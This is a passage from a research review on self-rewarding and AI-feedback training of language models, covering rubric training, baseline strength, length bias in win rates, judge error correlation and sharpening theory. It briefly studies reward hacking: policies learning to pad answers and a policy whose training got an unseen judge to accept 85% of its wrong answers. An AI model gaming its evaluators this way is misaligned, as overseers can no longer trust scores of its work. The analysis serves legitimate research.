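where $J$ is the small judge's score between 0 and 1, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose a specific rubric leads the judge to score the two answers 0.8 and 0.5, while a vague one gives both 0.9. If both have the right format, the specific rubric earns 0.51 and the vague one 0.30.

The label in each pair rests on the assumption that the newer answer is better. This is usually reasonable while training is going well. But if the policy has started to pad its answers, the rubrics will come to reward padding, because padding distinguishes the newer answers from the older ones.

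The correct choices in RewardBench 2 are known, so its scores don't depend on another AI's opinion of the answers. On this benchmark, the small judge's accuracy rose from 26.2% with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B to 46.0% with the trained rubrics. When an ordinary Qwen3-8B applied the rubrics instead, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 62.4%, a far larger improvement than meta-rewarding achieved on any of its tests. The trained rubrics also matched rankings based on experts' criteria for health questions more often, 58.4% of the time compared with 53.0%.

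The rubrics improved largely by becoming more specific. The share of criteria that were just short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, while the share containing an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one geometry problem, the rubric put 80% of its weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144. The model had in effect solved the problem while writing the rubric, so the small judge only had to check for that number. This helps when the model's solution is right, but when it is wrong, the rubric rewards the wrong answer.

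The effect on the policy was smaller. Across twelve benchmarks, most of them with known answers or program tests, the average scores were:

| Source of the rubrics | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 66.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, prompted | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on rubrics first and then frozen | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on rubrics and answers in alternation | 69.3% |

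Training the rubrics thus added 1.8 points over the same model's untrained rubrics. All of that gain came from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ (86.2% against 73.7%) and MBPP+ (68.5% against 58.4%). On the other ten benchmarks, the policy with trained rubrics was slightly worse on average. Program tests are hard to pass with style alone, so the coding gains are probably real, but the results don't show a general improvement.

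Better judging also didn't reliably produce a better policy. Li and colleagues varied several parts of the method, including the size of the judge and the kind of preference pairs. The most accurate version on RewardBench 2 never produced the best policy outright in any of these comparisons. For example, a 4-billion-parameter judge was right 61.6% of the time but led to a policy average of only 66.5%. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch between the accuracy of a reward model and the quality of the policy it trained.

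*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training and continued it for twice as long. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% to 61.0%. The policy learns nothing from prompts on which all its answers receive the same score. The share of such prompts stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. Short labels also made up 12% of the criteria at the end, compared with the 0.3% that Li and colleagues reported, although the two groups may have counted them differently.

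Their alternative trains the rubrics mainly on prompts where the answers differ but their scores are nearly the same. It raised the average on eight benchmarks from *EvoLM*'s 71.3% to 73.0%, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 46.0% to 49.2%. The answer that scored slightly higher under the old rubric is labeled as the better one. Since the old rubric could hardly tell these answers apart, many of the labels may be little better than guesses, which makes the improvement somewhat surprising.

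## How much of the reported gain over supervised baselines holds up?

Policies trained on same-size or self-generated labels are probably better than their supervised baselines, but some of the best-known gains look much smaller on closer inspection. Much of the first self-rewarding loop's AlpacaEval gain may come from longer answers, and the model it trained got worse on several tests with known answers.

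### Was the baseline too weak?

A supervised baseline is limited by the quality of the answers it was trained on. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many open-source developers fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then got their preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Preference training could then look effective only because it gave the policy its first training signal from GPT-4.

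They tested this on pretrained models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For RLAIF, they fine-tuned each model on example answers to 10% of the prompts, since more examples brought little improvement, and used the other 90% for DPO. Each preference pair had one answer from the model that wrote the examples and one from the policy. GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair and evaluated the final policies on AlpacaEval, using the same prompt for both tasks.

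| Example answers | Preference labels | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The usual supervised baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Often more than 10 points above that baseline |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as RLAIF with GPT-3.5 examples, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than GPT-4's example answers alone |

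The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 in all its roles. Sharma and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the improvement from RLAIF came from using a weaker model to write the training examples than to label the preferences.

A small simulation with 100 possible answers shows how imitation can work better than preference labels. The teacher's typical answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student improved more from imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers than from accurate labels on 500,000 pairs of its own, because its own answers were rarely as good as the teacher's typical one.

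The main experiment may make imitation look better than it is, because GPT-4 judged policies that had learned to write like GPT-4. AI judges often favor answers from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds that, in most of the pairings it tests, the judge favors a related model more than human raters and six control judges do.

Sharma and colleagues' explanation can't account for strict self-improvement, where the labeler is no better at writing answers than the policy. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The equivalent of fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers would be fine-tuning the model on its own answers, which gives it nothing better to imitate. Yet direct feedback produced a policy that people preferred to the baseline 66% of the time. Yuan and colleagues ran nearly this imitation test by fine-tuning a model on answers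 it had scored 5 out of 5. That didn't help, but DPO on the model's own preference pairs did.

The result of Lee and colleagues' Reddit experiment is less clear. The supervised baseline had learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries, which weren't very good. Raters chose summaries from the policy trained with PaLM 2 L's labels over the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. The same-size labeler was instruction-tuned, so it might have written better examples than the Reddit users. Fine-tuning the baseline on the labeler's summaries would have tested this, but Lee and colleagues don't report doing so.

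Even where a stronger labeler can't explain the gain, supervised training on better examples might match it. Yuan and colleagues' baseline learned from only 3,200 human-written answers. Vicuna 33B, which is half the size and learned from ShareGPT conversations, scored 12.71% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.94% for $M_1$, the loop's starting policy. Vicuna still scored below the two self-rewarded models, but its result shows that there was room to improve without preference labels. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) also found that the supervised stage has a large effect on final quality, mainly through the amount of data and the diversity of the prompts.

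A supervised model can even be worse than the model it started from, in which case beating it proves very little. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could already follow instructions. GPT-4 gave its answers an average of 3.59 out of 5. Fine-tuning on reference answers lowered this to 2.59, while reinforcement learning with a reward model of about the same size raised it to 3.99. The gain from reinforcement learning is 1.40 points over the supervised model but only 0.40 over the original one. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, supervised fine-tuning without written reasoning lowered a model's score on hard health questions from 0.1988 to 0.0004.

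Loops that start from a finished instruction-following model avoid this problem. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through supervised and preference training, and both self-rewarding and meta-rewarding still improved it. But when Ou and colleagues ran the two loops on the newer Qwen3-8B without the human-ranked judging examples, neither brought a lasting gain.

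More supervised training doesn't always close the gap with methods that use self-derived rewards. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the supervised model than under the original pretrained one, so no model has to write a judgment. This did better than extended supervised fine-tuning on tests of instruction following (IFEval), math (GSM8K) and chat (AlpacaEval), but extended fine-tuning did best on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

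A gain over the supervised baseline may show that preference training works without showing that self-judging is the best way to do it. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a self-rewarding loop did about as well with a 6-billion-parameter outside judge as when it judged its own outputs, and clearly better with a 13-billion-parameter outside judge.

### Did the answers win because they were longer?

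Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their models' increasingly long answers may have helped, but they report only raw win rates. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates three months after the loop was first published.

The opponent's answers, from GPT-4 Turbo, average 2,049 characters, so length control tends to raise the scores of models that write shorter answers and lower those of models that write longer ones. Other models on the leaderboard give a rough idea of what it would do to $M_1$ and $M_3$:

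| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| $M_1$ | 1,092 | 9.9% | Perhaps 17–20% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| $M_3$ | 2,552 | 20.4% | Perhaps 17–18% |

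The estimates for $M_1$ and $M_3$ assume that length control would shift their log-odds of winning by as much as it did for the two models with similar answer lengths. On that assumption, the entire gain disappears. The estimates are very rough because Dubois and colleagues fit the length effect separately for each model, and the effect for $M_1$ or $M_3$ could be quite different. The conclusion that $M_3$ did not really outperform Claude 2 or GPT-4 is much safer. Their length-controlled win rates are 8 and 10 points higher than $M_3$'s raw win rate, which length control would probably lower.

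By contrast, length explains almost none of the gain from meta-rewarding. The average answer grew by about 100 characters, and the raw win rate rose from 22.57% to 39.45%, almost the same increase as in the length-controlled win rate.

Length control removes some real improvement and can also reward bad answers for being short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were clearly better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of length control raised it to 25.9% because its regression attributed the losses to length. The final version limits how much the regression can attribute to length, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%.

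A developer can also raise the length-controlled score by choosing the right answer length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending only on the answer length requested in the prompt. This 6-point range is larger than meta-rewarding's 4-point lead over self-rewarding, though the models trained with those two methods produced answers of nearly equal length.

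Even a perfect length correction would leave the judge's other preferences in place. Feuer and colleagues found that AI judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. Win rates also depend on which model is the judge. When Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same contest, the win rate of the June 2023 GPT-4 was 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The ranking of the judged models stayed the same, so a judge can be useful for ranking models even if the size of the gap between them means little.

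AI judges can also be inconsistent. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare answers from 15 models with those of a GPT-4 opponent, showing each pair in both orders. Its verdict depended on the order in 58.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's instructions and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, so much of this inconsistency should average out over its 805 instructions, but small differences between models remain hard to trust.

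Using a different model for the final evaluation doesn't guarantee independence either, because a policy trained against one judge can apparently learn tricks that also work on others. Zhou trained a policy on math problems with three judges jointly supplying the reward. A fourth judge, not used in training, then accepted 85% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 56%, while the policy's true accuracy stayed the same.

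In blind ratings by Yuan and colleagues, $M_3$ won 79% of its comparisons with the baseline, excluding ties, compared with 86% in GPT-4's ratings. $M_1$ and $M_2$ also did worse in the researchers' ratings than in GPT-4's, but with only 50 prompts, that could easily be chance. The later models did better in both sets of ratings, which is the best evidence that the loop helped, though response length may have swayed the researchers too.

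The effect of length on people's judgments seems to depend on the task. When PaLM 2 L supplied the labels, Lee and colleagues' length correction lowered the policy's win rate by 12 points for summaries but only 2 points for helpful dialogue. In a test of harmlessness, where people rated each answer on its own, the correction raised the share of harmless answers from 88% to 91%.

AI judges sometimes give high scores to long answers that people find too wordy. Of the policies that Li and colleagues trained, the one trained with the similar-sized reward model got the highest average score from GPT-4, 3.99. A policy trained with a much smaller reward model scored 3.98. Human evaluators found that the first policy's answers tended to be too wordy, and the researchers suspect that the wordiness inflated its GPT-4 score.

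More recent papers sometimes check the effects of both answer length and the choice of judge. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that controlling for length lowered its own method's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard's second version by about 15%, from 20.40 to 17.30. The method still led two rival length-control methods, both in this check and when a second AI judge re-evaluated the same answers.

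### Did the improvement extend beyond chat?

Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on nine benchmarks with known answers, and scores on seven of them fell in both self-rewarding rounds. The table gives four of the nine, with the average of all nine in the last row:

| Benchmark | Supervised baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
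| GSM8K (math word problems) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| Average of all nine | 62.7 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

Yuan and colleagues describe performance as mostly maintained, which is fair for MMLU but generous for the other benchmarks. On average, $M_3$ scored slightly below the supervised baseline, though it easily beat that baseline in conversation. It scored 7 points higher than the baseline on GSM8K, but that advantage came from fine-tuning on judging examples before the self-rewarding loop began, and the loop reduced it.

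The losses may partly reflect how the tests work. On ARC-Challenge and four of the other benchmarks, the researchers counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model that has learned to write long, helpful replies could do worse at this without having lost any knowledge. This explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself, though longer replies might make an exact match less likely. The drop on GSM8K is small, at about 34 of 1,319 problems, and would not be convincing alone, but the declines are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

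GPT-4's MT-Bench ratings show a similar weakness, rising less for math, coding and reasoning than for other subjects. The reasoning score alone fell from 5.30 for the supervised baseline to 4.80 for $M_3$. MT-Bench has only ten questions per subject, so that fall may be noise, but the scores show no sign of a large improvement in reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues point to the lack of reasoning in their prompts, and note that OpenAI had seen preference training lower scores on some standard benchmarks, a side effect known as the "alignment tax". So the losses may come more from training on chat prompts than from self-judging.

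Later results suggest that the gains can be broader. Meta-rewarding improved results in 17 of 18 AlpacaEval categories, although mathematics and travel improved only slightly and GPT-4 was again the evaluator. *EvoLM*'s gains on coding tests are stronger evidence, but they did not extend to its other benchmarks.

### The main results side by side

In the table, a percentage is a win rate over the study's own baseline, and "points" are the change in win rate against a fixed outside opponent. A dash means the study reports no length-corrected figure.

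| Study | Labeler | Baseline | Evaluator | Raw gain | Length-corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries, distilled feedback | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | People | 68% | 59% |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries, direct feedback | PaLM 2 XS | The same | People | 74% | 65% |
| Lee and colleagues, dialogue, direct feedback | The starting policy | Instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS | People | 66% | – |
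| Guo and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS after supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Pro | 82.3% | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, two rounds | The current Llama 2 70B policy | Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on 3,200 answers | GPT-4 | 62.5% wins, 9.8% losses | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, self-rewarding, four rounds | The current Llama 3 8B policy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on judging examples | GPT-4 | 10.3 points | 10.0 points |
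| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, meta-rewarding, four rounds | The current Llama 3 8B policy | The same | GPT-4 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |
| Ou and colleagues | The current Qwen3-8B policy | Qwen3-8B | AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 14.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Sharma and colleagues, for contrast | GPT-4 | Various models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4 | Often over 10 points | – |

These rows can't be ranked, partly because the gains are in different units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, meta-rewarding's rise from 25.47% to 39.44% against GPT-4 Turbo implies that the final policy would beat its baseline about 66% of the time. Such conversions aren't reliable, even though this one comes close to Lee and colleagues' 65% for direct feedback on summaries. For example, Yuan and colleagues' raw AlpacaEval scores imply that $M_3$ would beat $M_1$ about 70% of the time. When GPT-4 directly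 compared $M_3$ with the supervised baseline, which was about level with $M_1$, $M_3$'s win rate was 76%, counting each tie as half a win.

A baseline fine-tuned only on Reddit summaries is also much easier to improve than Qwen3-8B, which already won more than half of its AlpacaEval comparisons before Ou and colleagues trained it. Finally, the length corrections differ: Lee and colleagues estimate what people would choose if the policy and its baseline wrote equally long summaries, while AlpacaEval estimates what an AI judge would choose if the model's answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

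## Why can a model learn anything from its own judgments?

A model gains no new information by labeling its own answers, yet some of the improvements seem real. The most likely reason is that models don't reliably use all the ability they have. Self-judging can bring out more of it by averaging away random mistakes, by taking advantage of cases where checking an answer is easier than producing one, and by making the answers a model already prefers more probable. None of these guarantees that the preferred answers are right.

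### Averaging away random mistakes

PaLM 2 XS picked the better of two Reddit summaries only 62.7% of the time. Suppose a labeler with that accuracy makes independent mistakes, so that one wrong label doesn't make another more likely, and it labels the same pair three times. The majority is right if all three labels are right or exactly two are:

$$0.627^3+3\times 0.627^2\times 0.373\approx 0.246+0.440=0.686$$

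Accuracy therefore rises from 62.7% to 68.6%. Nine labels would raise it to 78.7%, and 101 labels to over 99%.

Training can also average across different pairs. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs the better summary is always the more accurate one. The labeler would pick the more accurate summary in about 6,270 pairs and the less accurate one in 3,730. Chance would typically change that margin of 2,540 by only about 100 in either direction. The policy can therefore learn that accuracy matters, even though the labeler often picks the less accurate summary. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues' policy did only slightly worse when they replaced a labeler that was right 78.0% of the time with PaLM 2 XS.

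Averaging labels doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose a labeler always picks the longer summary, and the longer summary is better 62.7% of the time. Its accuracy is the same as before, but three labels for one pair will always agree, so the majority is still right only 62.7% of the time. A policy trained on 10,000 such pairs will learn to write longer summaries. Researchers can cancel position bias by swapping the two answers, but no similar swap corrects a bias toward length or a factual error.

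Real judges make both kinds of mistake. If the errors of $k$ labels have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the labels are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which still made them worth only about 3.5.

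Those judges were different models, and repeated verdicts from a single model probably share more of their errors. If the correlation were 0.8, for example, the eleven scores collected for each answer in meta-rewarding would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent scores. Kohli tried established, more sophisticated voting methods, but they closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

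If averaging were the whole explanation, a policy could improve only until it had learned the judge's consistent preferences, including the bad ones.

### When checking is easier than answering

A judge's consistent preferences may still be better than the answers the policy usually writes, because recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the *generation-verification gap*. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's answers, and let $s(x,y)$ be the score the model gives to its own answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Reweighting the answers by their scores gives

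$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,w\big(s(x,y)\big),\qquad \text{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi)$$

In the simplest case, the weight $w$ is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the model keeps only the answers it accepts. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and it accepts 32 of those and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 56 accepted answers, 57% are correct, so the gap is 17 points. If the model instead accepted 80% of both the correct and the wrong answers, accuracy among the accepted answers would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero.

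Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models by sampling 128 answers to each prompt. On math problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. For the smallest models, and for Llama 2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every judging method. Other tasks gave less predictable results, as these figures for Qwen2 show:

| Model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap (points) | 4×4 Sudoku: accuracy | 4×4 Sudoku: gap (points) |
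|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result makes sense if a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid takes only a few simple comparisons. The smaller models apparently couldn't make those comparisons reliably, so whether there is a gap depends on the model as well as the task.

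When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap was larger with more capable judges and smaller with more capable policies, because a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to spot. A labeler the same size as the policy is therefore not guaranteed to help, since it must be good enough to catch the errors that a policy of that size makes.

The gap also shrinks with training. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the math answers the models themselves had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same pace for every size. The explanation predicts this, because a policy that has stopped giving the answers its judge rejects has little left to learn from that judge. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap, but only because they had also learned to put their answers in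 the required format.

#### Half-learned facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate the trivia result. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models could still confirm the earlier facts for a while after they could no longer state them. A gap between confirming and stating can therefore exist for facts that a model has half learned or half forgotten.

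OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it could give the final score about half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

These tests may be easier than judging in a self-rewarding loop. The researchers supplied the altered scores, whereas in a loop the wrong answers come from the model itself, which already assigns them a fair probability. A model can also confirm a fact without rejecting answers that conflict with it. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models stated only the new answer but confirmed both. Such a judge couldn't tell a current answer from an outdated one. The researchers did not test whether a model could learn facts by training on its own verdicts.

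#### Newer models may gain less

More capable models don't necessarily benefit more from judging themselves. Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied 37 models on nine benchmarks with known answers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). They estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept answering until a judge accepted an answer. The gain was smallest when the model judged itself, larger with a judge from the same family and largest with one from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems also accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

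Song and colleagues found that the gap, as a share of the room left for improvement, rose with pretraining compute. But they studied older models that had only been pretrained. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This might help explain why the older self-rewarding loops brought no lasting gain when Ou and colleagues ran them on Qwen3-8B, although that test used chat prompts.

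A model may also be least accurate as a judge on the requests where it most needs help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) divides requests into those where a model could fix a flawed answer on its own and those where it needed a user's feedback. When the same model acted as a judge, it preferred the better answer 87.7% of the time on the first group and 72.2% on the second.

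### Sharpening what the model already prefers

Huang and colleagues give the most developed theory. They define *sharpening* as any process that moves a model's probability toward answers with a high self-reward, which is a score the model computes without outside help. A fully sharpened model always gives the answer with the highest self-reward:

$$\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_y\ r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$$

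The self-reward could be a judge's written score, but their theorems use the log-probability of the answer under the starting model, $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. With that reward, the best policy under the usual reinforcement learning objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

so a smaller penalty $\beta$ means more sharpening. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and that B and C begin with the same word:

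| Answer | Before training | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46.4% | 52.2% | 62.2% |
| B | 35% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 31.9% |
| C | 25% | 18.1% | 12.8% | 5.9% |

With $\beta=1$, for instance, the exponent is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, and dividing each by their sum gives the second column of results.

Before training, A is the most probable answer, but a model that always picks the most probable next word won't produce it. The word that opens both B and C has a 60% probability, so the model starts with that word and gives B. At $\beta=0.5$, A has more than half of the probability, and the same procedure gives A. Huang and colleagues prove that this procedure produces any answer with a probability above one half.

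A model can improve without new information because its probabilities already favored A, even though its way of writing answers didn't reach A. When answers are long, computing the probability of a given one is easy, but finding the most probable one can take an impractical amount of searching. Training does this search in advance and stores the result in the policy.

The same training can also do harm. Accuracy with random sampling rises from 40% to 62% if A is correct, but falls from 25% to 6% if C is correct.

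#### How much sampling it takes

The main theorems concern the number of samples a model needs. The important quantity is the *coverage coefficient*:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the starting model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. The coefficient is 2.5 if that answer always has a probability of 40%, and a million if it has a probability of one in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail, so halving the failures takes about four times as many samples.

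Fine-tuning on the most probable of many sampled answers comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage. Both methods still train toward the answer that the starting model ranks highest.

The experiments suggest that a model's most probable answer is often a good one. When Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers and kept the most probable, accuracy was higher than with ordinary sampling for every model and task they tried. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on such answers raised its accuracy on MATH problems by 19% relative to picking the most probable next token each time. On the easier GSM8K problems, the gain was only 2%. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat optimistic. In some cases, accuracy fell when the most probable answer was chosen from a larger number of samples.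 An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so short answers tend to have higher probabilities, and the selection sometimes favored answers that skipped the reasoning.

#### When the favorite answer is wrong

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a related result for majority voting. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common result and 0 otherwise. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best policy under that reward gives it a probability of

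$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, three full updates would raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. Real updates raise it by less. But as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable, the policy converges on that answer, whether or not it is correct.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one. Six training runs that mostly rewarded wrong answers still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. So sharpening can improve a model's general habits even when it reinforces a particular mistake.

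On a set of about 17,000 problems, training on majority-vote answers at first worked as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports the same pattern. In its experiments, removing the wrong majority labels made training stable, which suggests that the model had been reinforcing its own errors.

He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding loops from their analysis. However, one of their experiments suggests that a model's explicit verdicts can be a better training signal than its confidence. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Qwen3 models that learned from their own verdicts solved more puzzles than models that learned from their own confidence. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, but then recovered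 while the true success rate kept rising. The pretrained 1.7B model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

### Can more rounds make up for a poor start?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of sharpening to repeated rounds. In its model of the loop, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two answers to each prompt, and the reward for each answer is its log-probability under $\pi_t$. Training then fits the next policy to the difference between the two rewards. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, by contrast, the score comes from a written verdict, and DPO uses only which answer scored higher.

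They measure the quality of the start with the *policy condition number* $\kappa_0$, which is the same quantity as Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. A high value means that even the model's favorite answers have low probabilities. With $n$ examples and a class of possible models $\Pi$, there are hard cases in which one round of any self-rewarding method must have a failure rate of at least roughly

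$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x)\mid x)\le \tfrac12\right]\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Failure here means the new policy gives its own favorite answer a probability of one half or less. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, a single round can't make failure rare.

The result for $T$ rounds needs several assumptions. The class of models must contain the ideal policy for the objective, and the penalty $\beta$ must be small. The favorite answer must also beat the runner-up by some margin $\gamma$ and have a probability of at least $c$, for every prompt and in every round. The share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favorite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is then at most roughly

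$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Only $B_T$ depends on $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.04$ and $\kappa_0=16$, the sum $A+B_T$ is $5+4=9$ after one round, about 5.9 after two and 5.2 after three. The sum can never fall below 5, so almost all the benefit comes in the first few rounds. Fu and colleagues say this matches published experiments, where most of the improvement also came early.

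However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The minimum probability $c$ also applies to the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$ and $B_T$ never exceeds $A$. A very poor starting model makes $c$ small, which permanently raises $A$.

Long answers make this worse. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is at most about one in 38,000. With 10,000 examples per round, each extra round would then shrink $B_T$ by less than a fifth. For answers of several hundred tokens, $B_T$ would barely shrink.

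A more basic limitation is that the theorem measures success by the policy's confidence in its own favorite answer. A model that confidently gave a false answer to every question would have a failure rate of zero. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds improve the model's internal consistency rather than fit it to an outside preference. They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the bound still measures the policy's confidence.

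The theorem's reward comes from the model's probabilities, which also limits what the theorem can explain about loops with a written judge. A judge can give a low score to a very probable answer, or a high score to an improbable one. In Zhou and colleagues' loops, the written verdicts often disagreed even with the implicit reward, which also comes from the model's probabilities. Yuan and colleagues' results don't test the theorem, although they may resemble its exponential pattern.

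### Existing ability or new knowledge?

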